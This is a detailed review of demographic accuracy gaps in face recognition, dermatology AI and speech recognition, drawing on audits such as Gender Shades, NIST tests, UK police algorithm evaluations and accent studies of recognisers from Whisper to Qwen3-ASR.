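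## Tests of face recognition and skin diagnosis

The best-known audit of face software is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They sorted them by the Fitzpatrick scale, which divides skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. About 46% of the politicians had one of the three darker types, compared with 14% and 20% of the people in two test sets that researchers often used at the time. The error rates were:

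| Group | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Overall, the programs were wrong for between 6% and 12% of the politicians. Face++ made hardly any errors on darker-skinned men, so poor photographs of dark skin might explain only part of the gap. The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at the South African politicians, whose photographs were more alike. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data would fit these results, but outsiders could not inspect that data.

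*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, but it had also changed the classifier, so it is unclear how much the new data contributed to the improvement. The companies also knew about the test set and could have tuned their programs to it.

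### Matching faces

The programs tested in *Gender Shades* classify faces by putting each one in a category. Police searches and passport gates use programs that match faces by scoring how similar two photographs are. A program could mistake a woman for a man and still recognise her in another photograph, so the error rates in *Gender Shades* are not evidence of how often a police search picks out the wrong person. Gaps in accuracy between demographic groups can also change separately for the two tasks. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that gaps were shrinking among the newest programs that estimate age, a classification task.

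NIST, the US standards agency, tested 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 developers in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019). It used mugshots and photographs from visa and immigration applications and border crossings, about 18 million images in all. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photographs, NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for race and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

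When NIST tested how well algorithms compared two photographs, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common in one group as in another, while false negatives usually differed by less than a factor of three. Many algorithms had high false positive rates for African and East Asian faces. NIST also ran searches against a database of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, where false positives were more common for African American women. But *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software* (Price, 2019) reports that not every algorithm showed this difference, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

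Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Chinese developers presumably train on more East Asian faces than American developers do, so this is some evidence that the training data matter, though it is indirect because developers in different countries may also use different methods. Training on more faces from a group doesn't always help, as Gwilliam and colleagues found with Asian faces.

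### NIST's results in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition algorithms have become much more accurate since 2019. In a 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother, who presents NIST's face tests, says that a recent leading algorithm will reliably find a person who is in the database if the photographs are good and were not taken too far apart. But NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that error rates still differ between groups, with false positives varying much more than false negatives. False positives are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though some algorithms are exceptions.

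One chart in Grother's talk shows how often an algorithm from Innovatrics wrongly matches photographs of two men aged 20 to 35 from the same country. NIST set the threshold to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The actual rate was about 1 in 24,000 for men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 for men born in Ghana. NIST gives a rate of 1 in 72 for the same algorithm on women over 65 born in Nigeria. All the photographs were good frontal portraits.

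Such rates matter more in a search, because the program compares one photograph with everyone in the database. If it makes each comparison separately and the rates are low, then roughly:

FPIR = false match rate × number of people in the database

In an example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the algorithm never matches a woman with a man. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then about 20,000 / 100,000 = 20% for women and 80,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.8% for men. Women have 25 times as many false positives per search, although they make up a fifth of the database.

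Any comparison of FPIR between groups must therefore account for the makeup of the database. NIST's current search test uses photographs of about 350,000 people from four regions, including 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. For one algorithm, FPIR was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Dividing each rate by the number of women from that region in the database changes these ratios to about 60 and 50. The algorithm was therefore almost as prone to confuse two West African women as two East Asian women, but the database contained far fewer West African women. For another algorithm in the same test, no group's FPIR was more than three times that of East European women.

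Large gaps remain. In June 2026 Grother showed results for a search in which the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for East European men. A buyer can avoid much of the gap by choosing a different algorithm, and the differences between algorithms are evidence that a large gap is not inevitable.

### The algorithm on the UK Police National Database

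British police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. The searches use an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the algorithm, *Facial Recognition Technologies*.

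The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. The photographs included mugshots, selfies, and pictures taken with a smartphone and ordinary cameras, indoors and outdoors. The laboratory added one mugshot of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose mugshot was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose mugshot was left out.

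When the person was in the database, the algorithm ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The police can learn little from this about searches for people who are not in the database, because without a threshold such a search always returns somebody. The laboratory therefore repeated the analysis at five thresholds. At 0.9, the algorithm found 91.9% of the people who were in the database and had no false positives. At 0.8, it found 99.0%, with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 2.7%, and at 0.7 it found 99.8%, with an FPIR of 32.6%.

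At the 0.8 threshold, FPIR was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The results by ethnicity and sex were:

| Group | Correctly found at 0.9 | FPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
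| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

The main differences at 0.8 are unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 9.5 percentage points between Black women and Black men has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.4 to 14.6 points, calculated from the laboratory's standard errors. The interval is wide because the test included only 60 Black women. The standard error for Black women is also about twice what it would be if every search were independent, which suggests that the laboratory allowed for repeated photographs of the same person. The differences between Asian and Black subjects and between Asian men and Asian women were not significant. FPIR also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

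The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) does not give the threshold the police use, but it says that at this setting the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. It also says that the algorithm is more likely to return wrong matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". If the threshold was near 0.8, those circumstances included any search for a Black woman who was not in the database.

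The person at risk from a false positive is usually someone in the database who looks like the person in the search photograph. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the photograph, so the risk to each group also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated each group's share of the top wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.7. If the police searched for equal numbers from all six groups, Black women would make up 37% and white men 4%. If the searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would make up 9% and white men 29%. Black women would still be heavily over-represented, since they account for only about 1% of those arrests.

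The test probably understates how many false positives the police get. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, whereas many police images come from security cameras and doorbells. The Police National Database is also about 100 times as large as the test database. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory measured an overall FPIR of 0.2%. If false positives grew in proportion to the database, the rate would be 20%, but this estimate is rough because the real database has a different mix of people and some algorithms keep FPIR steady as a database grows. Officers review the candidates before acting on them, but the laboratory did not test how well they do this.

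### The IDEMIA replacement

The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company IDEMIA. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and almost the same database. IDEMIA's scores are on a different scale, so its thresholds are not comparable with Cognitec's. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody when the person was absent, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

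The laboratory also tried thresholds outside this range, where the algorithm did make errors. At a setting with an overall FPIR of 2.0%, the closest to Cognitec's 2.7%, the two algorithms compare as follows:

| Group | Cognitec FPIR (threshold 0.8) | IDEMIA FPIR (threshold 2,212) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

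None of IDEMIA's differences at this setting was statistically significant, but Black women had the highest false positive rate both here and at a lower threshold, where the overall FPIR was 5%. At a very high threshold, the rate of missed matches also differed by race. The algorithm found 95% of people overall, but 97.4% of Asian subjects, 95.2% of white subjects and 92.5% of Black subjects. IDEMIA's algorithm may therefore have a weaker form of the same problem, which has no effect while the threshold stays in the range where the algorithm makes no errors.

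It is uncertain whether the police can stay in that range. The highest score for a wrong match was 3,051 in a database of 180,000 photographs, and a database of 19 million offers many more chances of a higher one. Blurred photographs may also lower the scores of correct matches. Even with no errors among 60 Black women volunteers, the algorithm could still have trouble with up to about one Black woman in 20. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the IDEMIA test says that the department will also use other evidence when it recommends settings, and will monitor the service in use.

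Some of the difference between the two algorithms may come from the age of the Cognitec software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. Cognitec told the site that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias, but the laboratory did not test the newer version.

### Thresholds, photographs and training data

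The threshold largely determines the size of the gap. With Cognitec's algorithm, the difference in false positive identification rate (FPIR) between Black and white women was zero at a threshold of 0.9, about 10 percentage points at 0.8 and 57 points at 0.7. But no threshold would make this algorithm work equally well for Black and white people. At 0.8, it found 98.7% of the white subjects in the database, with an FPIR of 0.04%. At 0.85, the FPIR for Black subjects was still 0.6%, so the police would need a separate, even higher threshold for them to get as few false positives. The algorithm would then find fewer than 96.8% of the Black subjects in the database. It is therefore worse at telling Black faces apart, and raising the threshold only reduces false positives by increasing missed matches.

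The makeup of the database cannot explain Cognitec's results either, because the laboratory used about the same number of photographs from each of the six groups.

Photographs are a better explanation for false negatives. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Both make two pictures of the same person look less alike, which can create a gap between groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports tests of a system that compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. At a threshold that some police deployments have used, its recognition rate ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, and the differences by ethnicity and sex were not significant. The rate varied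 slightly more with the place and day of filming, from 84% in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, and that difference was significant.

Gaps between groups in false positives are harder to attribute to the camera, since NIST finds large gaps even in good portraits. But poor images can add false positives. Grother shows that shrinking a face to 32 by 24 pixels can give two different people a high similarity score. If police images of one group are worse than those of another, the gap in practice could be larger or smaller than in the laboratory.

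NIST attributes the gap in false positives to developers not training on diverse enough data and not training the algorithms to have equal false positive rates. Only the first is representation bias, because the second would remain even with a balanced training set. NIST cannot separate the two by testing finished products, and Cognitec and IDEMIA keep their training data secret. IDEMIA may have used more photographs of Black women, a better training method or a larger model.

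The results for Black men also complicate the missing-data explanation. At 0.8 their FPIR was 0.4%, much closer to that of white men than to that of Black women. A general shortage of Black faces would not by itself produce this result. A shortage of Black women in particular might, but this is uncertain because balancing the training data by sex did not close the gap in the experiment by Albiero and colleagues. Training data probably cause much of the racial gap in false positives, given the differences between Chinese and American algorithms and the experiments that varied race directly, but tests of finished systems cannot show how much.

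### Skin diagnosis on light and dark skin

Programs that diagnose skin disease from photographs have a similar problem. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test set called Diverse Dermatology Images, which contains 656 photographs of 570 patients at Stanford University's clinics. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis, so the answers do not depend on what a doctor could see in the photograph.

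Daneshjou and colleagues compared 208 images of the two lightest Fitzpatrick types with 207 images of the two darkest. They matched the patients in these two groups by type of diagnosis, age, sex and the date of the photograph, so that a different mix of patients would not create a gap. They then measured how well three existing algorithms ranked malignant lesions above benign ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

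| Algorithm | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

DeepDerm did no better than guessing on the darkest skin. At its usual threshold, it detected 69% of cancers on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest. ModelDerm detected 41% and 12%. There were only 49 cancers in the lightest group and 48 in the darkest, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

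The three algorithms had scored between 0.88 and 0.94 in their original tests, and most of the drop from those scores was unrelated to dark skin. HAM10000, for example, fell from 0.92 to 0.72 on the lightest skin and to 0.57 on the darkest. The Stanford images were probably harder to classify across all skin tones, because doctors had found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy and the algorithms had not been trained on photographs from that clinic. In the skin experiments by Alloula and colleagues, the source of the images also mattered more than patients' sex or age.

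Missing data still seem to account for much of the gap between light and dark skin. When Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned the algorithms on some of the diverse images, the gap closed on the remaining images. Fine-tuning also adapted the algorithms to Stanford's photographs, but that should have improved results for both light and dark skin. Because the experiment changed the training data, it is stronger evidence of cause than any test of a finished face recogniser. However, it used a small set of images from one institution, so the gap might not close in the same way at another hospital.

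Label bias may also contribute, because an algorithm learns the mistakes in its training labels. Many training sets rely on dermatologists who diagnose from the photograph alone. Daneshjou and colleagues compared such diagnoses with biopsy results and found that the dermatologists, like the algorithms, did worse on dark skin.

A larger experiment found a similar difference among doctors. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed 364 images of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors in 39 countries. The dermatologists gave the right diagnosis 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%, and both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Suggestions from an AI system that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin made both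 groups more accurate. But they helped the primary-care doctors more with light skin, so the gap in those doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin grew.

Doctors' lower accuracy on dark skin could come from their own training, which has traditionally used more pictures of light skin, or from the photographs. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, and underexposure hides more of its detail. If a photograph lacks the necessary information, a better camera or a biopsy would help more than a larger training set. The fine-tuning result suggests that the Stanford photographs contained enough information for the algorithms to do about as well on dark skin as on light skin, though not enough to do very well on either.

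## Tests of speech recognition across accents and dialects

An auditor can learn more from a wrong transcript than from a wrong face match, because the words often suggest whether the acoustic model or the language model failed. An unfamiliar accent or dialect can cause errors in either model.

### Acoustic errors and language errors

A traditional recogniser cuts a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long, and its acoustic model estimates how well each slice fits each sound of the language. The recogniser then combines these estimates with those of the language model to find the sequence of words, W, with the highest score:

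score(W) = P(audio | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model gives the first factor, the probability of this audio if the caller said W, and the language model gives the second, the probability that anyone would say W.

Suppose a bank customer says "card" with a faint final "d", and the acoustic model rates the audio three times as likely for "car" as for "card". If the language model rates "card" five times as likely as "car" in that sentence, the system chooses "card" by five to three. But if the language model was trained on few sentences like "my card not working" and rates "card" only twice as likely, the system chooses "car" by three to two. Better training data for either model could correct this error.

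Newer recognisers combine the two tasks. An encoder turns the audio into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the transcript piece by piece from those numbers and the words it has already written. Whisper's decoder learned about language from the transcripts of its training recordings. The newest systems use a large language model, already trained on huge amounts of text, as the decoder. Researchers cannot easily test the language part of such a system separately, so they look at the kinds of errors the system makes.

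In an example from *Connecting the Dots*, NVIDIA's Canary recogniser transcribed "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty". The wrong words sound like the right ones but make no sense together, so the acoustic side probably failed. In an example from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Whisper transcribed a sentence about police officers as "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". This looks like a failure on the language side, because the decoder kept producing text unrelated to the audio.

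A multilingual recogniser may have to guess the language before it transcribes, and it can also fail at this step. Feng and colleagues note that even leading systems often transcribe Singaporean English as Bahasa or Tamil.

### The 2020 test of five commercial recognisers

The best-known test is more than six years old, so it shows how recognisers performed then. Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers' interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) and the white speakers' from a Californian collection. The researchers used 2,141 short excerpts from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the excerpt's length.

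The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser was the most accurate, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least, at 45% and 23%. WER was above 50% for 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers. Average WER was also higher for Black men (41%) than for Black women (30%). In a hand-coded sample, the men used more dialect features per word.

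Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the source of the gap, starting with vocabulary. They listed every word that each recogniser had produced for any speaker and checked what share of the spoken words was on its list. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words spoken by Black speakers and 98.6% of those spoken by white speakers, so missing vocabulary could not explain the gap.

Next they considered the language models. The companies' own models were not available, so the researchers used three public ones and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step:

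perplexity = exp(−average of log P(next word))

A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', which means it predicted the Black speakers' words better. The other two models did too. One reason may be that the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651, compared with 6,280). But the models handled some dialect grammar badly. For example, GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor".

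Finally, the researchers compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap was just as large, which suggested that the acoustic models were the cause. If so, adding text in African American English to the training data would have improved these recognisers little, while adding recordings might have improved them a lot.

The comparison of identical phrases controlled for wording but not for recording equipment, since the two sets of interviews came from different projects. Li and colleagues later showed how much equipment could affect results for the tape recordings from Princeville. The comparison also doesn't completely rule out language modelling as a source of errors. Mojarad and Tang found many more errors where speakers dropped "is" or "are", which fits GPT-2's trouble with "he a pastor".

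### Errors on particular sounds

A study of the Pacific Northwest avoided much of the equipment problem by using recordings from a single American region, made under consistent conditions. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested four commercial recognisers as they were in 2022. The 16 speakers, four from each ethnic group, read lists of words inside the phrase "write ... today". The groups included Mexican Americans, whom the study calls ChicanX, and members of the Yakama, a Native American people. The word error rates were:

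| System | African American | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

White speakers had the lowest error rate on every system, though African American speakers matched them on IBM's. The largest gap was 14 percentage points, between ChicanX and white speakers on IBM's system. Each group had only four people, so one unusual voice could change these figures considerably.

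Linguists had already marked how each person pronounced certain sounds, so Scott and colleagues could check which pronunciations coincided with errors. Two vowel patterns stood out. Some speakers pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, and the recognisers sometimes wrote "cot" when these speakers said "caught". Some speakers pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, and the recognisers sometimes wrote one for the other. On most of the recognisers, both patterns coincided with errors more often for African American speakers than for white speakers.

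These vowels explain very little of the gap, however. In Scott and colleagues' counts, the two vowel patterns and simplified consonant clusters together coincided with only 36 of the 6,305 errors that the four systems made on African American speakers. The study shows that particular pronunciations can cause particular mistakes, but leaves most of the mistakes unexplained. Scott and colleagues attribute the pattern to a shortage of such pronunciations in the training data, but they could not inspect that data.

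Word lists also give a language model almost no useful context, because "write cot today" is about as plausible as "write caught today". They are therefore a good test of how well a recogniser distinguishes sounds, but a poor guide to how well it handles ordinary calls. Scott and colleagues expect dialect pronunciations to be more frequent in conversation, but the surrounding words would also help the recogniser more.

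Some recognisers transcribe sounds instead of words, which removes the problem of spelling and much of the influence of vocabulary. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested two of these and still found gaps between groups of speakers, though little consistent difference between men and women. The gaps are hard to interpret because the study scored the recognisers against standard pronunciations, which a program generated from written words. If a speaker said "tes'" for "test" and the recogniser transcribed it accurately, the missing "t" would count as an error. Saha and colleagues also used a more lenient score that ignores swaps between similar sounds, but it still counts a dropped consonant as an error.

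### Sixteen recognisers from 2021 to 2025

*Connecting the Dots* measured whether gaps in accuracy between accents had shrunk over time. The researchers ran 16 recognisers, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech in October 2021 to Meta's Omnilingual in November 2025, on eight datasets of accented English that none of the developers had used in their tests. One dataset covered accents of Britain and Ireland. The others mainly contained speech from people who had learned English as a second language, with some Mainstream US English for comparison. In all but one dataset, the speakers read aloud.

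For each dataset, the researchers compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap over the 16 systems ranged from 9 percentage points (southern British and Irish English) to 26 points (Mainstream US English and the English of Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*).

The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of these, L2-Arctic, even the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the British and Irish dataset, the gap narrowed for several years, then widened with each of the last three releases. With Omnilingual it was back to 9.2 points, about the average for the whole period.

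Newer systems were sometimes much worse than older ones. The researchers averaged the increase in WER across every pair of systems in which the later one had the higher WER. For speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, reading one set of short sentences, the average increase was 14.1 points, compared with 2.7 for speakers of Mainstream US English. The increases were significantly larger for the minority accent in six of the eight datasets. The largest was 65 points, for Nkore speakers, between the second version of Whisper's large model and Meta's MMS, a system designed to cover more than 1,000 languages.

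The researchers suggest that such setbacks go unnoticed because developers rarely test for them. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports considered accent diversity, and four of the ten model families had no evaluations that did. All ten families had evaluations that covered Mainstream US English. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not check whether setbacks were smaller in systems whose developers tested several accents.

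The comparison is a limited measure of progress because different teams built the systems with different data and for different purposes. A newer system was not always meant to improve on an older one. MMS, for instance, was designed to cover more languages, with some loss of accuracy in English. A customer who bought the best recogniser available each year might have seen steadier improvement than the whole series suggests.

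With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest decline in the other six datasets. Four of the eight datasets use the same speakers reading different texts, with about five speakers per second-language accent. In the only dataset of unscripted speech, the sole speaker of US English was one of the researchers. Choosing the accent with the highest error rate in each dataset makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical accent.

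None of the eight datasets was designed to test African American English, so the results mostly concern second-language accents. A shortage of recordings may cause those gaps, but some accents may also be harder for a system trained mainly on native speakers. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that the gaps may come from structural differences between English and the speaker's first language. If so, the less a speaker's first language resembles English, the more recordings of that accent a system might need to reach the same accuracy.

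### Dutch and other languages

The largest recent test in Dutch separates regional accents from learners' accents. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, as well as three they trained themselves. The speakers lived in the Netherlands or Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They read aloud and talked to a machine, which is closer to how people use a bank's automated telephone service.

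The largest gap between native and non-native speakers was 41.4 percentage points, compared with 16.1 between age groups and 11.7 between men and women. Regional accents mattered less. In the Netherlands, differences between regions were small for native children and teenagers, but among older adults every system did worst on people from the south. Zhang and colleagues found no large regional differences in Flanders.

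Zhang and colleagues trained three systems themselves, using about 690 hours of speech from native adults in both countries. Because the training data are known, the results provide some evidence about what causes the errors. The systems did fairly well with most regional accents, which the data included, and badly with learners, whom the data left out. Representation bias would produce this pattern. But most of the adult learners were beginners, whose speech may contain more hesitations and unusual grammar, so a system trained on plenty of learners might still transcribe them less accurately.

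The gap also depended on which learners took part. Systems made far fewer errors on learners in Flanders than on those in the Netherlands. When Zhang and colleagues compared learners at the same level of proficiency, differences of roughly 6 to 15 points remained. They suspect the cause was differences in the speakers, sentence length or what people said.

Zhang and colleagues tested Microsoft's Dutch and Flemish systems in June 2024 and again in July 2025. They compared five groups of speakers on four kinds of speech, which gave 20 results for each system. The newer Dutch system was worse in 19 of the 20, while the Flemish one had hardly changed. The Dutch system's gap between non-native adults and native teenagers still narrowed for three of the four kinds of speech, but in at least two of these it narrowed only because the system had worsened more for the native teenagers than for the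 non-native adults.

How an engineer sets up a recogniser can affect its accuracy more than a speaker's regional accent does. When Zhang and colleagues gave the second version of Whisper's large model long recordings instead of single sentences, its average WER fell by 12.2 points, probably because the decoder could use more context. The third version improved by 4.1 points under suitable settings. Under another setting, it inserted so much unspoken text into its transcripts of the long Dutch recordings that its WER exceeded 100%, which is possible because inserted words can outnumber the words spoken. A bank whose callers speak in short turns would not get the full benefit of long recordings.

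Regional gaps also appear in Mandarin, according to an earlier study cited by Zhang and colleagues. Comparisons between languages are less certain. The two recognisers tested by Saha and colleagues got an average of 42% of sounds wrong in English, Spanish and French, and 57% in eight languages with less training data, including Hindi, Arabic and Shona. The more lenient score reduced the first figure to 28% but left the second at 56%, so the gap nearly doubled. The researchers think their list of acceptable swaps, which gives priority to English, may not represent how sounds vary in many of the other languages. Some of the extra gap may therefore come from the scoring method.

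### Whether larger models close the gap

Many people hope that accent gaps will disappear as developers build larger models and train them on more data. The history in *Connecting the Dots* is weak evidence on this because the systems also differed in many other ways. Comparing smaller and larger models from the same family is a better test. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports results for nine models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, released in 2026.

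The researchers used two sets of recordings. For Fair-Speech, which Meta collected, Americans from seven ethnic groups all read the same prompts. The other set was the test portion of Common Voice, with six accents of English. These are the gaps in WER, in percentage points, for the three families with more than one size:

| Model | Size (billions of adjustable numbers) | Gap between Black and white speakers | Gap between Indian and US accents |
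|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 0.24 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Whisper medium | 0.76 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Granite-Speech | 2 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Granite-Speech | 8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

The best evidence that larger models do better comes from Whisper and Qwen3-ASR. As Whisper's size increased, its word error rate (WER) for Black speakers fell from 18.6% to 10.2%, and the remaining gap with white speakers could easily be due to chance. The larger Qwen3-ASR model had smaller gaps than the smaller one for both race and accent. It also had the lowest WER for Black speakers of the nine models, at 8.5%.

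A British study also found a smaller difference than the 2020 results might suggest. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) compared three speech recognisers on 349 people in the UK, some of whom spoke only English and others several languages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, although Whisper and Meta's Wav2Vec 2.0 did worse for Somali speakers. This is evidence against a large gap for every multilingual speaker, but it does not establish that the systems worked equally well for both groups.

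The same comparisons within model families also provide the best evidence against relying on larger models. Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group on all nine models. The larger version of IBM's Granite-Speech had a wider gap between Black and white speakers than the smaller version. Whisper's gap between Indian and US accents narrowed at first as the model grew, then more than doubled in the largest version. Even the larger Qwen3-ASR model had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers, three times the 2.8% for white speakers. These rates are much lower than those Koenecke and colleagues found, but part of the difference must come from the test, because read prompts are easier to transcribe than interviews.

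Whisper's results on Indian accents show that a larger model can make fewer errors of one kind and more of another. The large version replaced 8.3% of words with wrong ones, compared with 12.9% for the small version, so it was probably better at matching the sounds of Indian English. But inserted words rose from 3.2% to 9.6% of the words spoken and made up half of the large version's errors. Many of these insertions were phrases repeated over and over, so a few of the 511 recordings may account for much of the increase. On the same recordings, the five models with a large language model as the decoder all inserted words equal to less than 3.1% of those spoken. Whisper's problem here looks more like a fault in the decoder than a simple shortage of Indian voices in the training data.

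The results for white speakers are also hard to explain by a shortage of training data alone. Whisper's largest version had a WER of 9.4% for white speakers and 3.3% for Asian speakers reading the same prompts. Its training data seems unlikely to have included fewer white Americans than Asian Americans. The groups may have differed in age, recording conditions or how they read the prompts. Whatever raised the error rate for white speakers may therefore partly explain the narrow gap between them and Black speakers.

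On this evidence, scale alone has not closed the gaps. Larger models usually make fewer errors for most groups, which often reduces the gap in percentage points, but the gap can also grow, and the largest model in each of the three families still had unequal error rates across groups. Under the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues, adding data in the same proportions as before can leave the ratio between groups' errors unchanged, which may explain why the gaps persist. A larger model trained on more recordings of mostly mainstream speakers could therefore improve for everyone and still make several times as many errors for some speakers as for others.

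Results from the three systems that Zhang and colleagues trained support the same conclusion. One system used sound representations from a large multilingual model that Meta had already trained. This extra pretraining made it more accurate than the other two, and comparable to Whisper's second large version, but its gaps between groups of speakers were no smaller than theirs.

Even comparisons within a model family don't completely isolate the effect of size. Whisper's largest version had more training data than earlier versions as well as more parameters. To separate the effects of size and data, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same recordings, then repeat the training with more recordings of the underrepresented accents.

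Accuracy across accents may also depend on how heavily a system compresses audio before passing it to the language model, since compression could discard details that distinguish one accent's sounds from another's. Among three models with around two billion parameters, the ratio between the highest and lowest WER across accents was 1.8 for Qwen3-ASR, which compresses the audio least, 2.0 for NVIDIA's Canary and 3.3 for Granite-Speech, which compresses it most. But Granite-Speech had a smaller ratio across ethnic groups than Qwen3-ASR, and the three companies used different training data, so compression may not explain the differences.

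Background noise and silence can widen a gap between accents that looks small in clean recordings. When the researchers added moderate background noise, the larger Qwen3-ASR model's WER for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its WER for Canadian accents fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%. Inserting silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length roughly quadrupled the small Whisper model's WER for African accents but barely changed it for Canadian ones. Pauses and background noise are common on the telephone, so a bank that chose a recogniser based on tests with clean recordings could underestimate how often it would fail callers with some accents.

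## Tests of chatbots and voice models across languages, dialects and accents

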